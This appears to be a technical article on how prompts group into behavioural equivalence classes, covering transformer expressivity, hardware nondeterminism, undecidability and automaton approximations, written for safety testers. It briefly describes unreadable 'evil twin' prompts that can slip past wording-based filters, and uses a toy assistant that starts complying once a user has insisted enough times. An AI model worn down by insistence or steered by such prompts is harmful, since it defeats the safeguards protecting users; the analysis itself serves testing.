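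When two prompts collapse, the model will produce the same next token for both, even if the correct tokens differ. If a model has the same final state after two strings with different numbers of ones, it can't count the ones correctly in both. Long runs of repeated text are therefore worth testing separately, including cases where a single token at the end changes the right answer.

### Unreadable prompts with familiar effects

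Prompts that look nothing alike can also get similar responses from a model. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed and McCabe, 2023) reports that many ordinary prompts have "evil twins", which people can't read but which lead a model to respond in a similar way. Some twins found for one model also work on others.

A prompt and its twin produce similar responses, but the model's internal states differ. *Intriguing properties of language models*, a summary of this research from George Washington University, reports that a simple classifier can distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a small part of the model's internal activity. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for a prompt and its twin are similar in the early layers, diverge in the middle and become similar again near the end. This fits the injectivity theorem, since two prompts can have different states throughout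 and still produce nearly the same distribution over responses.

A tester therefore can't group prompts by how similar their wording is. The two questions about the locked car had almost the same wording but deserved different responses, and an evil twin gets the same response as another prompt while sharing hardly any of its wording. A test set of only readable prompts, or a filter that looks for suspicious wording, can miss part of a class defined by behaviour.

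A prompt and its twin may still start to produce different outputs once the user adds another turn. Unreadable prompts also seem fragile to small edits, which *Talking Nonsense* (2024) reports can stop them working in up to 97% of cases. But *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) describes earlier work in which shuffling the tokens disrupted such prompts more than natural ones, less, or about equally, depending on the model family.

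### When one prompt differs from itself

On real hardware, the same prompt can give slightly different next-token distributions on different runs, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

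The order in which the software adds numbers can depend on other people's requests. A server usually processes several prompts together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random numbers used for sampling doesn't remove this variation. A tester who wants the output to depend only on the prompt also has to keep the order of the arithmetic fixed.

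Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts were short texts such as film reviews and text messages, and the models always chose the most likely next token. Changing only the batch size, between 4, 8 and 16, had these effects:

| Number format | First generated token differs | Token 20 differs or an earlier one did |
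|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 2.1% of prompts | 25% |
| float16 (16 bits, finer rounding) | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| float32 (32 bits) | none | none |

In bfloat16, the change moved the models' internal vectors by about 1% of their length, roughly eight times as much as in float16, which keeps three more binary digits. The first token can change only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, but a changed token becomes part of the input for every later token, so the differences accumulate. Khatri gave the models text without the usual chat formatting, so the rates may differ in a chat product.

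The noise is also large compared with the threshold in the collision search. The typical change in Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3% of a vector's length. For any vector longer than about 48, that is more than 0.62, the smallest distance Nikolaou and colleagues found between two different prompts in that model's final layer. Two prompts can therefore have states that differ in exact arithmetic but are closer together than the states from two runs of the same prompt.

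A prompt's output distribution can change with server load. If a tester requires the distributions from two runs to be exactly equal, a prompt may not even be equivalent to itself, so the relation isn't reflexive. The tester should first send the same prompt many times under different server loads and measure how much its distribution varies. Differences between two prompts that are smaller than this variation shouldn't count, since otherwise the equivalence classes would depend on how busy the server was.

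Quantised equivalence doesn't fully avoid the problem, because a probability near the edge of an interval can cross it from one run to the next. Suppose the noise moves a probability by up to 0.001, and the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With ten intervals, about 1.8% of probabilities are close enough to an edge to cross it, compared with about 20% with 100 intervals. More prompts will therefore change class between runs if a tester uses finer classes.

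An operator can reduce the noise by using software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *DiFR* (2025), this removes much of the variation on fixed hardware, but results can still differ between types of chip and between software systems. Someone testing a commercial service usually controls neither the chip nor the software.

Coarser judgements vary much less between runs. Khatri trained simple classifiers to detect properties such as sentiment from the models' internal activity. Between runs, only 0.076% of the classifications changed for the prompt itself, compared with 12.9% for generated text that had diverged. A tester can therefore trust a coarse comparison of what happens immediately after a prompt more than a comparison of two long transcripts, which may differ even if the prompt was the same.

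## How many classes a transformer has when context is unbounded

A deployed model can read only finitely many different texts, so it can have only finitely many classes of prompts. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that any language model with a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a context window of $K$ tokens is a Markov chain whose states are the strings of 1 to $K$ tokens. At each step, the chain appends a token with the probability that the model gives it, and drops the oldest token if the window was already full. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, the chain has $2 + 4 + 8 = 14$ states.

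A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 100,000 tokens has $100{,}000^{100{,}000} = 10^{500{,}000}$ possible full windows. Even for GPT-3, a model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions at about $10^{9632}$, compared with about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens of training text. Because the number of windows is finite, a complete list of classes exists, but nobody could write it down, and knowing that it exists doesn't help us work out which prompts belong in the same class.

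The sliding window does limit how late a difference can appear. Once a continuation is $K$ tokens long, it fills the window and none of the original prompt remains in it. If two prompts can be distinguished at all, some continuation of at most 99,999 tokens distinguishes them, whereas the general bound for finite automata guarantees this only within about $10^{500{,}000}$ tokens. But there are still $10^{499{,}995}$ continuations of exactly 99,999 tokens.

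Zekri and colleagues prove that if nothing stops the generation, the chain eventually settles into a single long-run distribution over contexts, whatever the prompt was. A tester who compared only long-run behaviour would therefore put all prompts in one class. But settling can take a long time. A tiny model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three took about 300 steps at temperature 1 and had still not settled after a million steps at temperature 0.2. A model with a longer window can do plenty of harm before it settles.

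### Why theorists remove the limit

Every yes-or-no rule on finitely many texts is regular, whether a program follows it by counting or by looking up each text in a huge table. To distinguish counting from table lookup, theorists let the input grow. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that input length is not a parameter of a transformer, because the same weights can process a string of any length, just as a finite automaton can. Unbounded context is the idealisation in which a fixed model processes inputs of any length.

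Testers can also use the idealisation to predict what will happen when developers lengthen the context window. If a model has finitely many classes with unbounded context, the number of classes stops growing at some window length. Otherwise, longer windows keep adding new ones.

A transformer might have infinitely many classes because its memory grows with the input. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the newest token's query $q_n$ with the key $k_j$ of every token so far, and its output is a weighted average of their values $v_j$:

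$$h_n = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_n \cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_n \cdot k_j}}$$

The software stores the keys and values in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. If a model has 32 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value per token, each with 4,096 16-bit numbers, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 52 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens.

A recurrent network, an older design, keeps a single vector of fixed size and computes the next vector from the current one and the next token. If the vector consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, the network can be in at most $2^{65{,}536}$ states, however long the input is, so it has finitely many classes.

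*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a recurrent network can compute an attention head's output with two running totals, one for the numerator and one for the denominator. Both totals depend on the query $q_n$, so this result does not show that a transformer needs only a fixed-size memory. The next token has a new query, which generally gives the earlier tokens different weights, so the software has to compute new totals from the individual keys and values.

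### An assistant with infinitely many classes

Suppose an assistant complies whenever the user has insisted more often than not, that is, when the i's outnumber the o's, and goes back to refusing if the o's catch up. Let $d(x)$ be the number of i's minus the number of o's in a conversation $x$. The assistant complies after $x$ exactly when $d(x) > 0$.

Adding a continuation $z$ to a conversation $x$ changes its difference from $d(x)$ to $d(x) + d(z)$, so two conversations with the same difference are Nerode equivalent. Conversations with different differences are not equivalent, because some continuation separates them. If $d(x) > d(y)$, any continuation with $d(z) = -d(y)$ brings $y$ to exactly zero and leaves $x$ above it, so the assistant complies after $x$ and refuses after $y$. For example, if $d(x) = 5$ and $d(y) = 3$, adding ooo lowers the differences to 2 and 0. There is therefore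 one class for every integer, which makes the number of classes infinite.

The number of classes is still infinite if we record only whether a violation has ever occurred. All conversations in which the assistant has complied at some point then form a single class, but those in which it hasn't still differ in how many more times the user has to insist before it does. For example, three i's in a row make the assistant comply after a difference of −2 but not after −5.

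A single attention head can implement this assistant. Let every key be zero, so that every token gets the same weight, $1/n$. Let the value be +1 for an i and −1 for an o. The formula then gives

$$h_n = \frac{d(x)}{n}$$

For the conversation iioi, the output is $(1 + 1 - 1 + 1)/4 = 1/2$. The rest of the network only has to comply when this number is above zero. In exact arithmetic, this test works for conversations of any length, so even a transformer with one layer and one head can have infinitely many Nerode classes.

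Neural networks can also learn this rule from examples, at least at moderate lengths. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of recurrent network and a transformer on 18 formal languages, with strings of up to 500 symbols. The architectures generalised perfectly to longer strings only on regular languages and on Majority, the language of this assistant.

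### How the answer depends on the arithmetic

Exact arithmetic is not available on a computer. Suppose the software adds up the +1s and −1s in order, keeps the total as a 32-bit floating-point number and divides at the end. This format represents every integer up to 16,777,216 exactly, but adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The majority assistant then has one class for each total from −16,777,216 to 16,777,216, or 33,554,433 classes. If the total were kept in bfloat16, where adding 1 to 256 gives 256, there would be 513.

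The number of classes is now finite, but this helps a tester less than it seems to. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window. No conversation that fits in that window can reach the 32-bit limit, so the assistant behaves just like the ideal assistant in all of them.

For transformers in general, the number of classes depends on how attention works, how precise the numbers are and how positions are encoded. Each result below covers a whole kind of transformer. A proof that all transformers of a kind have finitely many classes applies to every trained model of that kind. A proof that infinitely many classes are possible shows only that suitable weights exist, so a particular trained model may still have finitely many.

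#### Hard attention

With hard attention, a head copies the value of the single best-matching token instead of taking an average. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies such transformers with causal masking, where each token can attend only to earlier ones. Without information about positions, these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the languages one can build from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. All star-free languages are regular, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem each such transformer has finitely many classes.

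The cache still grows in these models, but a short record can replace it. Suppose a head breaks ties between equally good matches by choosing the most recent one. In the first layer, two i's have the same key and the same value, so the head's output depends only on which tokens have occurred and, in a tie, which of them came last. A list of the tokens in order of their latest appearance is enough to determine that output. With only i and o, there are five such lists: the empty one, i, o, io and oi. The first layer can therefore produce only finitely many vectors, and the same argument then applies to each later layer.

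A rule can have few classes and still be hard for a transformer. The assistant that complies after three insistences and the one that needs two in a row both have star-free languages. An assistant that complies whenever the number of i's is even has only two classes, but its language isn't star-free, so no transformer of this kind can implement it.

It also matters whether a token can attend to itself. In Yang and colleagues' main result it can't, but in standard transformers it can. If a hard-attention model without position information allows this, it can't distinguish a symbol from the same symbol repeated, so it treats i and iii the same and can't implement even the three-insistence assistant.

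#### Position information

Real transformers do receive information about positions. Yang and colleagues prove that if this information repeats with a fixed period, hard-attention models can recognise more regular languages, such as the strings of even length, but still only regular ones. Prompts would therefore still fall into finitely many classes.

If the positions follow a pattern that never repeats, there can be infinitely many classes, even if each position carries only one of two marks. For example, the next-token probabilities of Carrasco and colleagues' model depended on whether the length was on the list 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, .... A transformer can reproduce this model if its position information marks the numbers on the list. Yang and colleagues give a different example, in which a string must have equally many a's and b's on either side of a marker, and the position information identifies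 the midpoint. A chat model couldn't use that position information, because it would have to know the text's final length while still reading it.

#### Soft attention with fixed precision

Ordinary transformers use soft attention, the weighted average in the formula above, and store values in a fixed number of bits. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, study such models with causal masking, no attention from a token to itself and no position information. They show that these models recognise exactly the languages of partially ordered automata, which never return to a state after leaving it. The same limit holds when the models predict the next token.

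The three-insistence assistant meets this condition because its count only goes up. The assistant that needs two insistences in a row doesn't, because an i brings it one step from complying and an o then returns it to its earlier state. Hard attention can handle this assistant, so the more realistic kind of attention is weaker here.

Rounding limits how many tokens a head can attend to. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens, each weight is $1/n$, and for large enough $n$ the computer rounds it to zero. Li and Cotterell assume that the software rounds the weights before taking the average, so their theorem doesn't cover the 32-bit majority assistant, which divides last. With a fixed number of bits, the order of operations can change which rules a model can follow.

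Li and Cotterell also trained small transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The table gives the best accuracy over 15 runs for some of the languages:

| Language | Partially ordered? | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with b | yes | 100% |
| Contains an a somewhere before a b | yes | 100% |
| Contains ab with nothing between | no | 62.1% |
| Ends with b | no | 64.8% |
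| Even number of b's | no | 52.1% |
| Some number of a's, then equally many b's | no | 83.3% |

The pattern fits the theorem, but rounding to zero can't explain the failures. The models used 32-bit numbers, and Li and Cotterell note that none of the test strings was long enough for the attention weights to round to zero. The failures are therefore evidence about what training finds at these lengths, while the theorem covers all parameter settings and all lengths. Li and Cotterell also leave open how much common position encodings would add.

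If the model also stores each token's position in a fixed number of bits, the stored positions must eventually repeat or stop changing. A fixed-size record can then again replace the cache, so the model has finitely many classes. For a growing cache to produce infinitely many classes, either the precision must grow too or the positions must follow a pattern that never repeats.

#### Precision that grows with length

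Theorists often let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length. A model then uses about 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million, which is enough to count the tokens. The majority assistant works at every length under this assumption, so infinitely many classes are possible.

Kolaitis and Sengupta compare such models with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A language is in the class $\mathrm{AC}^0$ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can recognise it using only AND, OR and NOT gates, with the number of gates growing at most as a power of the input length. $\mathrm{TC}^0$ also allows gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1. Soft-attention transformers can recognise only languages in $\mathrm{AC}^0$ if their precision is fixed, and only languages in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ if it grows with the logarithm of the input length. $\mathrm{AC}^0$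 circuits provably cannot decide whether most of their inputs are 1, so the majority assistant needs the growing precision.

These circuit classes measure how hard a computation is, not how many Nerode classes a model has. Rabin and Scott's example, the set of strings with some 0s, a 1 and the same number of 0s, has infinitely many Nerode classes. But it contains at most one string of any given length, so a single AND gate (with some NOTs) can check strings of that length. Telling whether the number of i's is even takes only two Nerode classes, but $\mathrm{AC}^0$ circuits can't do it. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) recognises regular languages with transformers whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the length. It cites experiments in which training seemed to need this growth for some automata.

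The main cases are:

| Attention | Precision | Position information | Languages | Nerode classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | any | none | exactly the star-free ones | finitely many |
| Hard | any | repeating | exactly the regular ones in $\mathrm{AC}^0$ | finitely many |
| Hard | any | two marks, endless pattern | some non-regular ones | can be infinite |
| Soft | fixed | none | exactly those of partially ordered automata | finitely many |
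| Soft | grows with length | allowed | only ones in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, including Majority | can be infinite |

The first, second and fourth rows assume causal masking and that no token attends to itself.

### Why the last state is not enough

A transformer's last-token state can take only finitely many values, but that doesn't guarantee finitely many classes, as it would for a recurrent network's state. Two prompts with the same last-token state can have different caches, and a later token can attend to the part where they differ. Having the same last-token state is therefore an equivalence relation with a finite index, but not a congruence. The number of last-token states limits how many different predictions the model can make at one moment, but not how many different futures the prompts can have.

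Suppose an assistant replies "OK" after every turn until the user asks whether turn $k$ was i or o, which it then answers correctly. After 30 turns, it replies "OK" to all $2^{30}$ (about a billion) possible conversations. But any two of these conversations differ at some turn, and asking about that turn gets different answers, so each conversation is in its own class. Among conversations of exactly 30 turns, the majority assistant has only 31 classes, and the three-insistence assistant has four.

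A tester who compared only the model's final vectors would put all billion conversations in one group. The table's fixed-precision and hard-attention cases have a finite number of classes because a record of fixed size could replace the whole cache without changing any later output, not because the last state has a finite number of possible values.

### When the model writes its own working

So far the model has given its verdict right after reading a text. If it first writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, it can reread them and use them as memory. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, soft-attention models with growing precision stay inside $\mathrm{TC}^0$ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number can grow as any power of the input length, transformers that average over the best-matching tokens can solve exactly the problems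 that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. With unlimited steps, they can simulate any program.

The earlier proofs of that last result relied on hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves it for soft attention by having a transformer simulate a counter machine. A counter machine follows a finite list of instructions to raise or lower a few counters and test whether they are zero, and such machines can compute anything that a computer can. The transformer writes one token for each instruction it carries out. To find a counter's value, it compares how many earlier tokens raised the counter with how many lowered it. The majority assistant makes the same comparison as a check for whether a counter is above zero, if the counter starts at zero and changes by one at a time.

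Jiang and colleagues' construction works without position information when the input is a single letter repeated, but not for arbitrary inputs, since a transformer without position information can't even recognise palindromes. For arbitrary inputs, the transformer also needs the relative positions of tokens, which let it turn the input into a single number that a counter can hold.

### No general test for equivalence

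This theorem implies that for some transformers, no procedure can decide whether two prompts are equivalent. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that no procedure answers this question correctly for every program.

Let $L$ be the set of strings $p\#z$, where $p$ is a program that eventually stops, # marks the end of the program, and $z$ is any text. A computer can confirm that a string belongs to $L$ by ignoring $z$ and running $p$ until it stops. Jiang and colleagues' theorem implies that some transformer can do the same. Given $p\#z$ for any program $p$, the transformer writes out the steps of $p$ and produces a special token, say "done", if and only if $p$ stops.

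The tester compares the prompts $p\#$ and $q\#$, where $q$ is a program that obviously loops forever, and records whether the model ever writes "done".

- If $p$ stops, the model writes "done" after $p\#$ and never after $q\#$, so the empty continuation already distinguishes the prompts.
- If $p$ never stops, the model never writes "done" after either prompt, whatever text $z$ the tester adds, so the prompts are equivalent.

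The prompts are therefore equivalent exactly when $p$ never stops. A procedure that decided equivalence for every pair of prompts would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

All the prompts that end with a program's # fall into two classes here, one for programs that stop and one for those that don't, but it is hard to tell which class a prompt is in. If "done" stands for a violation and would appear after ten million tokens, a tester who gives up after nine million will misclassify the prompt.

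The proof doesn't make every pair of prompts hard, or every model. If a tester has a finite automaton for a model, a program can minimise it and check whether two prompts lead to the same state. And the result for the specially built transformer rests on several idealisations:

- The context window and the length of the response have no limit.
- The numbers inside the model become more precise as the text gets longer.
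- Attention scores are multiplied by the logarithm of the length, so that a head can still focus on a few tokens in a long text.
- Some units in the network jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, which ordinary units can only approximate.
- The designer chooses which relation between positions the model can use.
- The model always picks the highest-scoring token.
- The tester's verdict covers the whole response, even one that never ends.

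Random sampling alone would spoil a long simulation. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a run of ten million tokens has about a 0.005% chance of containing no mistakes. Jiang and colleagues prove that an idealised learning procedure would find suitable weights from long enough examples, but this doesn't guarantee that ordinary training would find them.

### Bounded systems, summaries and notes

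One objection to assuming unbounded context is that real transformers run on hardware with fixed precision and fixed memory, as *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) points out. Equivalence is decidable for such a system. If a model always picks the top token and its arithmetic is reproducible, it enters a loop once its whole context repeats and produces nothing new after that. A tester could in principle run every continuation until it reaches this point.

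The objection is correct, but the procedure is useless in practice because a context might first repeat after about $10^{500{,}000}$ steps. Agarwal and colleagues note that a tester who can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every input in a set to prove that the model behaves properly on all of them. Only structure in the set or in the model can reduce the work. Without such structure to use, a tester will find the bounded problem hardly easier than the undecidable one.

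Many current agents use compaction instead of a simple sliding window. When a long task nearly fills the context window, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The text in the window still determines what happens next, so the number of states remains finite. Conversations that are reduced to the same summary become equivalent from then on, even if one of them contained a warning that the summary left out. If the model samples its summaries, the same conversation can end up in different classes on different runs.

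Compaction also removes the limit on how late a difference can appear. In a sliding window, a prompt has no influence once $K$ newer tokens have pushed it out. A summary can keep a detail and the next summary can copy it, so an instruction from the first turn could still change the agent's behaviour millions of tokens later. A tester can't rule that out by checking continuations of up to 99,999 tokens.

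An agent that can write files and read them back has memory outside its context window. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of a finite control unit and an unlimited tape. A model with a fixed window could serve as the control unit, with its files as the tape. If storage were unlimited and the model followed its instructions without error, equivalence would be undecidable again. Real storage is finite, but one terabyte of files can have about $10^{2{,}400{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ different contents, far more than the $10^{500{,}000}$ possible windows.

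When a model can use files, the text it has read no longer determines what it will do. Two agents can have identical context windows but different notes, and the continuation "open your notes" will distinguish them. To call two situations equivalent, a tester has to compare the files as well as the prompts, including files the agent has not opened.

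## Finite-state and finite-rank approximations of a transformer

A list of a transformer's classes is far too long to use even if the context window is bounded, and it may be infinite otherwise. A tester could instead look for a smaller machine that behaves almost like the transformer, and study that. The machine might have only a few states, or its state might be a short list of numbers that can take infinitely many values but still follows simple rules.

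### The table of prompts against continuations

Imagine a table with a row for every prompt and a column for every continuation. Row $p$ and column $s$ hold the value that some function $f$ gives to the joined text $ps$. This table is the Hankel matrix of $f$:

$$H_f[p,s] = f(ps)$$

Let $f(x)$ be 1 if an assistant complies after $x$ and 0 if it refuses. Two prompts are then Nerode equivalent exactly when their rows are identical, so the number of classes is the number of different rows. For the assistant that complies after three insistences, part of the table looks like this:

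| Prompt | iii | ii | i | (nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no i | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one i | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| two i's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| three or more i's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows from which we can build all the others by multiplying rows by numbers and adding the results. Here it is 4, the same as the number of classes. The rank cannot be higher than the number of different rows, since repeated rows don't increase the rank, but it can be much lower.

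A weighted automaton is a finite automaton whose $d$ states each hold a number, instead of one state being active at a time. It starts with a row of $d$ numbers, $\alpha$, multiplies it by a $d \times d$ matrix $M_\sigma$ for each token $\sigma$ it reads, and finally multiplies by a column $\beta$ to get a single value:

$$f(\sigma_1 \cdots \sigma_n) = \alpha\, M_{\sigma_1} \cdots M_{\sigma_n}\, \beta$$

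A function has a Hankel matrix of finite rank exactly when some weighted automaton computes it, and the smallest such automaton has as many states as the rank. Agarwal and colleagues credit this theorem to Schützenberger (1961).

To see why an automaton with $d$ states can't give a rank above $d$, write $M_p$ for the product of the matrices for the tokens in $p$. The calculation splits where the prompt ends:

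$$f(ps) = (\alpha M_p)(M_s \beta)$$

The prompt affects the result only through the $d$ numbers in $\alpha M_p$, so every row is a combination of $d$ fixed rows. Conversely, if the rank is $d$, we can pick $d$ prompts whose rows generate all the others. Adding a token $\sigma$ to each gives $d$ longer prompts whose rows are again combinations of the original $d$, and the coefficients form the matrix $M_\sigma$.

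A hidden Markov model is a special case of a weighted automaton. It moves at random between states that an observer can't see and produces tokens as it goes. According to *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), a hidden Markov model with $S$ states produces a distribution of rank at most $S$. But *Implementation and Learning of Quantum Hidden Markov Models* (2022) points out that some distributions over strings have finite rank even though no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce them. Weighted automata can produce these distributions because their weights can be negative.

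### Finite rank with infinitely many classes

Suppose a source secretly tosses a fair coin before it starts writing. If the coin lands heads, it writes another a with probability 0.5 at every step, and otherwise ends the text. If the coin lands tails, it writes another a with probability 0.9. The probability that the text begins with at least $n$ a's is

$$f(a^n) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.5^n + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.9^n$$

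Each further a makes tails more likely, so the probability of yet another a rises:

| a's so far | $f(a^n)$ | Probability of tails | Probability that the next token is a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.643 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.764 | 0.806 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 0.854 | 0.841 |

The Hankel matrix has rank 2. Each row from the third on is 1.4 times the row before it minus 0.45 times the row before that. In the first column, for example, $1.4 \times 0.7 - 0.45 \times 1 = 0.53$. A weighted automaton with two states, one for each result of the coin toss, therefore computes every entry exactly.

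The entries are probabilities of whole texts, so a row also reflects how likely its prompt was. Two prompts have the same future if one row is a multiple of the other. No two rows here are multiples of each other, because the probability of another a keeps rising towards 0.9 without reaching it, so this source has infinitely many classes under exact comparison.

Most of those classes hardly differ. After 20 a's, the probability of another a is within 0.000004 of 0.9. If a tester rounds probabilities down to tenths, the next-a probabilities become 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and so on, and the probabilities of ending become 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and so on. Only three classes remain: no a's, one a, and two or more. An ordinary three-state machine can therefore predict each next-token probability to within 0.1.

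### Beliefs about a hidden state

In computational mechanics, the study of structure in random processes, two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same distribution over futures. Causal states are the classes a tester gets by comparing distributions exactly after every continuation.

An observer who knows how a source works can predict it by keeping a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state. In the coin example, if $b$ is the probability of tails, the probability of another "a" is $0.5 + 0.4b$. The beliefs all lie on a line, but there are infinitely many of them.

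Some sources have only a few classes. Suppose a source repeats the pattern "0, then 1, then a random digit", and an observer starts reading at an unknown point. After 00, the observer knows that the next digit is 1, because two 0s in a row must be a random 0 followed by the fixed one. After 10, two positions in the pattern are equally likely. Working through all the cases gives seven beliefs and therefore seven classes, although there are only three hidden states and the rank is 3.

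Small transformers can learn to represent such beliefs. In one experiment, a transformer was trained on strings from a process with three hidden states. An observer's possible beliefs about the hidden state of this process form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the model's last layer to the observer's belief reproduced the fractal.

This is less surprising if the next-token probabilities already determine the belief, since any good predictor's last layer then contains that information. In other processes, different beliefs can give the same next-token distribution and lead to different predictions only later. For some of these processes, the last layer didn't represent the beliefs well, and the pattern was spread across earlier layers. A tester who compares only final vectors could therefore miss a difference that the model represents and that will affect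 its later predictions. The regression also requires knowing the hidden process in advance, which nobody does for ordinary text.

### What a tester could decide with such a machine

If a tester had a weighted automaton with $d$ states that matched a model exactly, it would be easy to check whether two prompts are equivalent. The tester would compute $\alpha M_p$ for each prompt, divide it by the prompt's probability, and check whether any continuation gives the two results different values.

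Continuations of at most $d-1$ tokens are enough to compare any two prompts. Each continuation $s$ contributes a column of $d$ numbers, $M_s\beta$, so at most $d$ columns can be independent. If allowing one more token produces no column independent of the earlier ones, longer continuations won't either. For an automaton with 1,000 states, a suitable set of 1,000 continuations is therefore enough for every comparison. An algorithm can find that set by lengthening continuations one token at a time and keeping only those that add an independent column.

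Safety testers also want to know whether any conversation makes a violation likely, and this can be undecidable even for finite machines. A probabilistic automaton moves at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on each input symbol it reads. By a classical result, no procedure can decide for every such automaton whether some input makes it accept with a probability above a given threshold, such as one half. Linear algebra can settle whether two acceptance probabilities agree on every input, but the threshold problem is about how high one probability can get over infinitely many inputs.

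*Implementation and Learning of Quantum Hidden Markov Models* also cites a proof that no procedure can determine whether a distribution over strings has finite rank. The rank of part of the table is only a lower bound on the rank of the full table. If a table of 10,000 prompts has rank 50, the full table's rank is at least 50 and could be infinite.

### From a transformer to a weighted automaton

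Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to build a weighted automaton from a one-layer transformer. They start from their recurrent version of an attention head, which holds only for a fixed query. Their formulas also mistakenly divide by the total weight in the output step, after the updates have already done so. Omitting the division in the output step fixes this.

They then choose a maximum length $\theta$ and fill in the Hankel matrix for all prompts and continuations of up to $\theta$ tokens. They use the singular value decomposition to find the closest matrix of a chosen rank $r$, and derive the automaton's matrices from the result.

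They prove that if the finite table has rank exactly $r$, the automaton gives the same value as the network for every string of up to $\theta$ tokens. If the table is only close to rank $r$, the error is at most proportional to how far the table is from rank $r$.

The theorem therefore supports the conversion method, but it doesn't show that transformers are close to small automata. It holds for any function from strings to numbers, including a random lookup table, and it sets no limit on $r$. The majority assistant, which a transformer with one layer and one head can implement, is an example of how $r$ can grow. When the prompts are sorted by how many more i's than o's they contain, each row of the table has 1s in a few more columns than the row before. For prompts and continuations of up to $\theta$ turns, the rank is $2\theta$. Over all lengths the rank is infinite, so no weighted automaton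 computes the assistant's verdicts exactly.

The method also requires a prohibitive amount of computation. Even at $\theta = 2$, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives about $10^{10}$ prompts, so the table has $10^{20}$ entries and the decomposition takes on the order of $10^{30}$ operations. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially with $\theta$ and that they haven't been able to try the method on a real transformer.

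### Low rank in log-probabilities

The best evidence about rank in real language models comes from a different table. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, define an extended logit matrix. Its rows are prompts $h$, and each column combines a continuation $f$ with a possible next token $z$. The entry is the logarithm of the token's probability, minus the average of the logarithms for all tokens in the vocabulary:

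$$L[z \mid hf] = \log \mathcal{M}(hf)(z) - \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z' \in \Sigma} \log \mathcal{M}(hf)(z')$$

A Hankel matrix of probabilities contains the probabilities of whole texts, while the extended logit matrix contains logarithms of next-token probabilities. Either matrix can have finite rank when the other has infinite rank. The coin-tossing source has a Hankel matrix of rank 2, but its extended logit matrix has infinite rank because the rule that links each row to the two before it no longer holds after taking logarithms. The opposite happens with a source whose log-odds of writing another a fall by 1 with every a. Its extended logit matrix has rank 2, but the probability of $n$ a's shrinks faster than any geometric sequence. No weighted automaton can reproduce this, so the Hankel matrix has infinite rank.

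Golowich and colleagues computed parts of this table for five trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: two OLMo models, a Llama, a Gemma and a Mamba, which is not a transformer. They used up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, which were fragments of text from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and code. A full table would have about $10^{13}$ entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation.

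To see how close the tables were to low rank, they looked at their singular values, which measure how much each additional dimension contributes. The $i$-th singular value was roughly proportional to

$$i^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above 0.5 for most of the tables. It was about 0.374 for OLMo-1b before training.

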